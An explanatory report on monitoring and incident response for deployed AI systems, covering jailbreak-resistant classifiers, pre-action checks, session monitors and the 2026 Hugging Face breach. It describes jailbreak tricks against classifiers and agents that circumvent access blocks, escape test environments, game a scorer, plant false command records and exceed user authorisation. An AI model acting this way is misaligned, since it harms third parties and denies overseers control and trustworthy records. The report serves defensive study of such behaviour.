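A detector's performance also depends on the model it monitors. In one test in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), a detector called DDM went 238,456 records between false alarms with one type of model and 1,408 with another on the same data. With the first model, DDM had the best overall score of the three detectors tested but missed 70% of the drifts. In the paper's main experiment, which used ten detectors and 16 data sets, no detector was best on every measure.

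Teams choosing a drift detector mostly have to trade speed against false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026) compared detectors on supply-chain forecasts. A detector that monitored forecast errors caught 92% of drifts but took 12 days, while statistical tests took six days but raised more false alarms. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced unnecessary retraining to about once a month.

### Attacks and innocent changes look alike

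If the share of payments from new devices jumps overnight, criminals may have automated their purchases, or a popular phone may have gone on sale. The index is calculated only from shares, so it can't distinguish between these causes if they produce the same shares. An analyst would check whether the payments have addresses, delivery details or recently opened accounts in common. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the customers haven't changed at all. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit record, which adds one credit enquiry per customer. A model that treats frequent enquiries as a warning sign now rates every customer as riskier. The index shows a shift, and someone has to find out why.

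These tests can detect some attacks. Rabanser and colleagues' best method detected 90% of the shifts made with adversarial images when given 10,000 images. But at least a tenth of the images in those experiments were adversarial, and the researchers say they don't offer the method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

A fraudster needs far fewer payments than it would take to push the index past 0.1. If 200 of a day's 100,000 payments are fraudulent and all 200 are large, the share of large payments rises from 20% in the original baseline above to 20.16%. The index is then about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the 0.1 threshold. If the fraudster copies the usual mix of small, medium and large payments, the index doesn't change at all. An index that measures one input at a time will also miss ordinary values combined in an unusual way, such as large purchases made at night while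 the totals for each size and each hour stay normal.

Checking a random sample by hand does not depend on the statistics, but, as with poisoned documents, it misses most rare cases. 1,000 checks would find about two of the 200.

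## Watching language models and agents at work

The statistical tests that suit a fraud detector would probably have missed the session in which the email assistant forwarded the invoices, because finding it requires reading the text.

There is too much text for people to read, so software screens it first. A classifier scores each request and answer, or each action an agent is about to take. A second language model may then review whole sessions, and other software links alerts from the same account, before staff read what remains.

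### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that had not learned to refuse wrote examples of both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers created more examples by translating these, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

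One classifier checks the request, and a second checks the answer while the model is writing it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, so a late cut is of limited use.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and the software around it had kept sending up to 128 more tokens.

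The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so the researchers built a milder version. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of live requests and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

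### The 2026 successor

Attackers learned to exploit the fact that the two classifiers read the request and the answer separately. They scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, or had the model answer in code words, so that each text looked innocent on its own. These tricks also degrade the model's performance. On a set of hard science questions, one reduced a Claude model's accuracy from 74% to 32%, but another only reduced it to 49%, and a better trick might reduce it less.

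In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Their testers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, but the safeguard used 50% more compute.

To bring the cost down, the researchers put a much cheaper check in front. While choosing each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

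probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, w and b are values the probe learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute a anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't set off an alarm.

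If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. A false alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the team could set a low threshold for flagging.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got usable answers to more than five of eight test questions.

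| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

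The saving in computing is large and plausible. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. The drop in refusals is less impressive than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but the old design refused only 0.073% when rebuilt for comparison, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

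The evidence for the gain in robustness comes from very few events. At the first design's rate of 0.0187 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the test questions and the payments between rounds. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of trying. Expert attackers with automated tools found some for the two-stage design without a probe, but only outside the bounty programme and with a lot of effort.

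### Why most alerts can be false

A false-alarm rate well below 1% can still bury the people who read the alerts. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions, 100 of them truly harmful, and its monitor catches 95 of the 100. If the monitor also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 10,000 false alerts. Its alert precision is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

so analysts open more than a hundred alerts for each real case. At ten minutes an alert, that is about 1,700 hours of reading, or most of a working year for one person. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001% there are only 100 false alerts. Precision rises to 95 / 195 ≈ 49%, and the reading takes less than a week.

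At the higher false-alarm rate, catching the last five harmful sessions would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, which would hardly matter to the analysts. Precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and how rare the harm is. If 10,000 of the sessions were harmful instead of 100, the monitor with the 0.1% rate would also reach 49% precision. A vendor who tests a monitor on a set where half the sessions are attacks will therefore report a precision that no customer is likely to get.

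Adding another check is the usual way to get from the first rate to the second. If it clears 99% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 90 real cases and 100 false ones remain. This only works if the two checks make different mistakes. An employee who legitimately wants invoices sent to an outside accountant may set off both, because the email looks the same as the attack unless the check has information identifying the accountant. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their larger classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did about which exchanges were suspicious, which probably explains why the pair worked so well.

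### Checking an action before it runs

Agents usually cause harm through their actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a developer's computer and used to ask the developer to approve most of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic had a research firm test how carefully people read approval requests. The firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than developers would, the 13.6% figure may understate how often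 developers would refuse. Those differences less easily explain the decline over a session.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check that replaces the developer's approval. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check, which saves time on routine work. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier instructed to block when in doubt first gives a one-word verdict. It reasons at length only if that verdict is "block".

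The first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second pass also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second pass could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

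If 0.4% of checked actions are wrongly refused, an agent that takes 200 of them has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). Claude Code therefore gives the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it look for a safer way. The system calls in the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This means the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a call, and instructions hidden in an email never reach the classifier. For the email assistant, the classifier would receive a request to summarise new mail and a call that sends invoices to a stranger, which should be enough to block the call. However, it can't determine where the agent got a name or a file.

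The check does much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The check missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (81%). Some of these never reached the classifier because Claude Code lets that kind of action through, but the check missed 70% even of those it should have examined. The test used an older Claude model and was built to be hard, so the 81% is weak evidence about ordinary use.

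Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, wrote attacks against the classifier before and after this change, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work.

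Another outside test provides little evidence of how well the check works, because the three Claude models tested resisted almost all prompt injections without it. The average success rate was 0.09% with the check off and zero with it on.

### Reviewing whole sessions afterwards

A series of actions can be harmful even if each one looks harmless. In one case at OpenAI, a programming agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step stood out, before switching to a permitted method.

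A monitor that reviews whole sessions flagged this case. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how it works. OpenAI's staff use these agents on the company's own systems, where an agent can sometimes read the code of its safeguards and try to change it. The monitor is a second model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads the full session within 30 minutes of its end, including the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before acting). The monitor assigns a category and a severity, and staff investigate the suspicious cases.

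In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly, or one in 20,000 sessions if the total was 20 million. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own.

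The monitor covers more than 99.9% of this traffic, but a gap of 0.1% in 20 million sessions would still be 20,000 sessions. The uncovered traffic comes mainly from unusual or local setups, and unusual setups are a likely place for something to go wrong.

OpenAI concludes that its agents too readily work around restrictions to finish a user's task, but it has found no sign of motives beyond the task. In the "access denied" case, the standing instructions had encouraged the behaviour. After OpenAI reworded them, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

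### How far to trust the monitor

The monitor is an OpenAI model reviewing other OpenAI models. If the agents started to scheme, the monitor might have the same tendency and leave the evidence out of its report. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system has accepted that the company needs to watch for this. The researcher says the company still relies mainly on the strongest models partly because the main misbehaviour so far has been a fixation on completing the task, not scheming. Several monitors, including older models, also review each session, which helps, but models from one company could easily miss the same problems.

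The evidence about what the monitor misses is weaker still. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, as well as others. But employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably easier to catch. The number of reports also matters. If there were 30, a monitor that misses 9% of such cases could still have flagged them all.

The researcher answers that an agent would first have to think of a way past the monitor, and would probably do so in the written notes that the monitor reads. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* offers some support, reporting a study in which models almost always failed when they tried to steer their chain of thought. The argument holds only as long as the notes accurately reflect the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI itself expects them to become harder to monitor if training puts enough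 pressure on them.

Reading sessions at random would rarely turn up something the monitor missed, just as spot checks rarely find poisoned documents, so teams plant attacks to test it. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several ways and that it can't yet say confidently how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

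### Before, during or after

Only a check before the action would have kept the invoices inside the company. Such a check delays every action it covers, has to be quick and cheap because it runs so often, and interrupts people's work when it makes a mistake. A review after the session delays nobody, so it can use a slow, expensive model to examine everything that happened. It would find the forwarded invoices within about half an hour, which is too late for those invoices but may be early enough to take away the assistant's send-mail tool before the same message works on the next employee.

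The choice therefore depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action. A later review is good enough when a team can restore a file from a backup or reject a code change that nobody has merged. Sending data to an outsider or deleting the only copy of something needs a check first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI has also tried monitoring a model during the session. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built to work for long periods, which failed in ways that the tests before release had not covered. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model and added a monitor before restoring some of that access. According to OpenAI, the monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and it can pause the session and alert the user. It can catch a plan spread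 over many small steps before the last step, which neither a check on single actions nor a later review can do reliably. However, it relies on the user reading the alert, and people who have already approved 50 requests may not read it.

Reading every session with a strong model is expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. Most organisations that use agents don't have that much spare compute, so they would have to review a sample of sessions or use a cheaper model to choose which ones the expensive model reads.

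### Linking alerts by account

Some misuse, such as copying a model through its normal interface, only shows up across many sessions. Someone looking for a jailbreak may be blocked hundreds of times before one attempt works. The one serious weakness in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. An attacker who spends that long on one account accumulates many refusals, and the vendor can close the account before the attack succeeds.

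Counting refusals also produces many false alarms at scale. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 2,000 of them collects one flag on average. If the errors are independent, about 0.37% of such customers will collect five or more, so closing accounts at five flags would catch about 3,700 innocent people in a million. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a chemistry teacher will set off a chemical weapons classifier more often than an accountant will. A high count is a good reason to have someone read the flagged requests rather than close the account automatically. A determined attacker can also avoid a high count by spreading the attempts over several accounts.

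*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of service, even where people adapt a model to produce images of child sexual abuse. Some participants didn't know how their organisation planned to respond to alerts. It can also be hard to know who is using which systems, because employees who have approved AI tools may still put some questions to AI services through personal accounts. When a developer releases a model's weights publicly, there may be no central operator and no accounts to monitor.

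The report collects experts' views and does not test any method. The experts wanted standards for what to monitor and how, but found few. They also doubted that human review could grow as fast as the use of the systems.

### What the logs expose

The log can connect the assistant's send-mail call with the message that caused it only if it contains that message. The mailbox also holds salary letters and sick notes, and many of its senders work elsewhere and never agreed to be monitored. A complete log of an agent's work gathers all of this in one place, where an intruder or a curious colleague could read it.

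Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's activities can be enough for an outsider to identify its user, according to work cited by Rao and colleagues. Some companies publish only totals and summaries of how people use their models, which protects individuals better but leaves out the details an analyst needs to investigate a specific incident. Privacy law and promises to business customers can also prevent a company from sharing its logs with people who could help.

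Alert precision matters for privacy as well as workload. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the invented example, staff would read the sessions of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. At the 0.001% rate, they would read the sessions of about 100. OpenAI's monitor passes only suspicious sessions to staff, and IT Brief UK reports that the company presents this as a way to limit human reading. The monitor still processes everything, including the chain of thought, so those records need protection too.

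A team could keep the full text of every session for a few weeks and of flagged sessions for longer, then keep only the tool calls and their times. This limits what a thief could steal. But if the monitor missed the email with the hidden instruction and a supplier asks about the leaked invoices three months later, the team will have a record that the assistant sent them but not the text that explains why.

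## Responding when something goes wrong

The people who receive an alert about the forwarded invoices must decide quickly, often before they know what happened. NIST's current guidance for this work, finalised in April 2025, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. It organises its advice around the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-61 Rev. 3 Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* lists them as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST (2025) considers all six vital to incident response, including those that come before an incident. A team can't shut down a model quickly if nobody knows where it runs or who may switch it off.

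When an incident occurs, the team declares it, rates its severity, contains it, preserves evidence, finds the cause, restores the service and reviews what happened. AI playbooks mostly keep this sequence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts each phase of NIST's life cycle, according to RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook*, a consultant's blog post. RockCyber says the phases need adapting because conventional responders isolate machines, read logs, patch the flaw and restore from backups, but someone who attacks a chatbot may have done nothing except type questions.

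AI incidents often involve no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents covered by the media between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The share may be lower today, because the sample ends before chatbots and agents came into wide use. The sample may also undercount attacks, since companies can keep many of them out of the news.

### Declaring an incident and rating it

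Declaring an incident gives someone the authority to interrupt normal work, and the severity rating determines how much they may interrupt. The rating should reflect both the damage so far and the damage the system could still do. For example, one stolen batch of invoices may be a modest loss, but if the email that caused the theft is in 400 mailboxes and the assistant can still send mail, the loss could be far larger by evening.

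The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that seek approval for critical decisions from fully autonomous ones that nobody supervises. The same alert also deserves a higher rating when the agent is fully autonomous, because nobody has to approve its next action. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) adds harms that a security team might not look for, such as bad management decisions based on a model's errors and losses from agents' automated transactions.

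Teams often have to act before they know whether an alert is real. Suppose a one-hour pause costs $20,000 and would prevent an incident that costs $5 million. Pausing is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real incident exceeds 0.4% (20,000 / 5,000,000). Waiting for proof usually means acting too late, but a team that pauses for every alert will soon lose its colleagues' support. Teams therefore need a separate class of severe alerts for which they pause by default.

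### Containment, from narrow to broad

Containment limits the damage while the cause is still unclear. The main options for an AI system are:

| Option | What it stops | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Misuse by one user | An innocent customer may lose the service | The same attack from another account |
| Tighten a filter | Requests that resemble the attack | More refusals of harmless requests | Reworded attacks |
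| Remove a tool | Every action that needs the tool | Legitimate jobs fail for all users | Harm through the remaining tools |
| Roll back | Faults that arrived with the latest version | Users lose later improvements, including safety fixes | Weaknesses that older versions share |
| Withdraw the model | All use of the model | Customers lose the service | Copies that the team has overlooked |
| Pause training | Incidents during training, and further learning of the bad behaviour | Delays and idle computers | Models already in use |

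Tightening a filter can block many more harmless requests, even if the refusal rate stays low. Suppose a company handles 10 million harmless requests a day and tightens its filter so that the share it refuses rises from 0.05% to 0.38%, the rates Anthropic reported for its 2026 and 2025 classifiers, respectively. The number of wrongly refused requests rises from 5,000 to 38,000 a day.

Rollback works best when the team knows when the fault began. OpenAI could return to an earlier GPT-4o in 2025 because the problem began with an update. Rollback can also work during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, resumed from a version that had not yet learned the habit,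 and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

Developers have to set up some of these options before an incident. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that developers of the most capable models should keep control over access to them and agree in advance with business customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop offering the model but can't withdraw the copies on other people's computers. A hospital that has built a service around a hosted model also needs to know what will happen to its patients if the model is suddenly withdrawn.

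### Evidence, cause and recovery

Containment can destroy evidence. If the team restarts the assistant, deletes the malicious email and changes the standing instructions, it may be unable to reproduce the incident. The reading list *Incident Response* names the records that matter for language models: the standing instructions, logs of what the model retrieved, traces of its tool calls, and snapshots of embeddings (the lists of numbers that let a system search text by meaning). Conventional investigators would start with disk images and captured network traffic. The team should also record the exact model version, because a vendor may replace a hosted model at any time.

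With these records, the team can test an explanation by replaying the session. Suppose they run it 100 times with the hidden instruction and 100 times without it, and the assistant forwards the invoices in 12 of the first set and none of the second. If the instruction made no difference, the chance of all 12 falling in the first set would be less than 1 in 5,000. The replays would confirm that the instruction triggered the forwarding, but the team still wouldn't know why the model obeyed it or why nobody had limited the assistant's permissions.

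Restoring a backup is riskier than usual if the assistant keeps notes between sessions. RockCyber lists memory poisoning among the threats to AI systems, and a backup taken after the attack could restore the hidden instruction along with the notes. The team must therefore clean both the mailboxes and the stored notes before giving the assistant back its send-mail tool. PointGuard AI's *Responding to AI Security Incidents* describes the next steps in OWASP's guide to generative AI incidents: the team reruns adversarial tests before full deployment, and afterwards holds a review to document the cause and update the playbooks.

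### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its released models have so it could measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

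These are the main dates in the response, from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over a shared software server, and take it offline |
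| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down the last version it has found of the research model's family |

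The monitoring worked in June. Responders traced the alert to the right test and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Their mistake was letting the test continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and responders found evidence of this on July 5. How careless the decision was depends partly on how much the on-call staff could see in June and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

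The response on July 5 was more thorough, but it treated the incident as a server flaw. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to its maker. Those steps would have been sensible against an outside intruder, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the steps did not remove them. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

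The people in charge on July 5 also didn't understand the significance of the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Outside observers have been more critical. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, judged the company's incident response a failure. This reading seems right for the weeks before the attack, although the agents also used software flaws that nobody knew about.

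Attributing the attack required evidence from both companies. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server. Either company could have kept investigating its half of the incident for some time without recognising the other half.

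Containment on July 20 began within hours. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. They also cut off outbound network access from the test environment before deciding which connections to restore. Withdrawing the model took nine days, even though OpenAI had never released it and only a few of its staff used it. The company had reported all work with the model family shut down by July 23, but then found another version and stopped it on July 29.

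Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more familiar response, in which the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its main difficulty was speed, because the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

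### What the outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

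The investigators worked out from these records that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. To check how complete the records were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

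The agents' motives are harder to establish. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and hoped to fool it. Hiding the answers better would help with the first motive but not much with the second. OpenAI's figures support the view that impossible tasks were important. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with unsolved tasks may also have run longer, giving them more time to find the board, but the tasks would still be part of the cause.

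The evidence also had flaws. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained false records of commands, which agents had planted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but couldn't rule out subtler ones. A company that expects to investigate its agents should keep a second record where the agents can't alter it.

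There were also far too many transcripts for the investigators to read themselves. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly on agents that read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. The counts are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what individual agents intended.

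The limits on scope matter most for judging the response. The investigators couldn't run the main research model to test their explanations, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The evidence on those three subjects comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike. METR now wants outside experts to have broader access after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this would include running the models involved and analysing their training data.

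### How OpenAI paused and restarted its work

OpenAI lifted its pause in stages. Right after the incident, the company stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

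Restarting in stages let OpenAI try the new controls on smaller runs first. Some training and testing continued throughout, so the word "pause" is misleading. OpenAI decided for itself when its conditions were met, though an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the remedies.

The new rules address the June mistake. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof from whoever wants to stop a test to whoever wants to continue it. OpenAI is also defining who may approve a restart and which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It hopes eventually to shut down severe cases automatically.

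OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents openly discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so the result is a poor guide to how well they'll detect the next one. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and staff didn't act on an alert in June.

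OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts put the computing cost of investigating the incident at between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes the delay to research.

### Anthropic's search for incidents of its own

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on July 23. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. The models were instructed that they had no internet access, but the company had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

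These incidents were over by the time anyone found them. A letter from US Representative Casar's office points out that the earliest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic had not indicated that its own systems would ever have caught them. At OpenAI, about eight days passed between the break-in and the alert.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts that an AI agent had helped select as likely to involve internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that the selection had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then ran a simple scan for signs of internet access on 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

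The search found all four known incidents, which is only moderately reassuring. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

The company also had to correct its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. To test this, its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with different evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote. Publishing before the analysis was finished was probably still right, because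 it let the affected companies act sooner, but early statements about causes need clearer warnings that they may change.

Anthropic could no longer stop the attacks, so its containment consisted of preventing more. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31, both kinds of test were running again, along with most of the training. A new classifier monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

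Outside testers now have to check before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor the model while it works. They also have to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead a model to doubt that anything it sees is real.

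When Anthropic also ran its monitors on the old transcripts, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor that reviews sessions afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The check in Claude Code, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents first reported.

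METR has also agreed to investigate these incidents, on broader terms than at OpenAI. It has eight weeks, with an option to extend, and can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### How ready the responders were

Of the 28 organisations interviewed for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020), 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Playbooks have appeared since, but in 2026 even companies with unusual expertise were missing things that the playbooks depend on.

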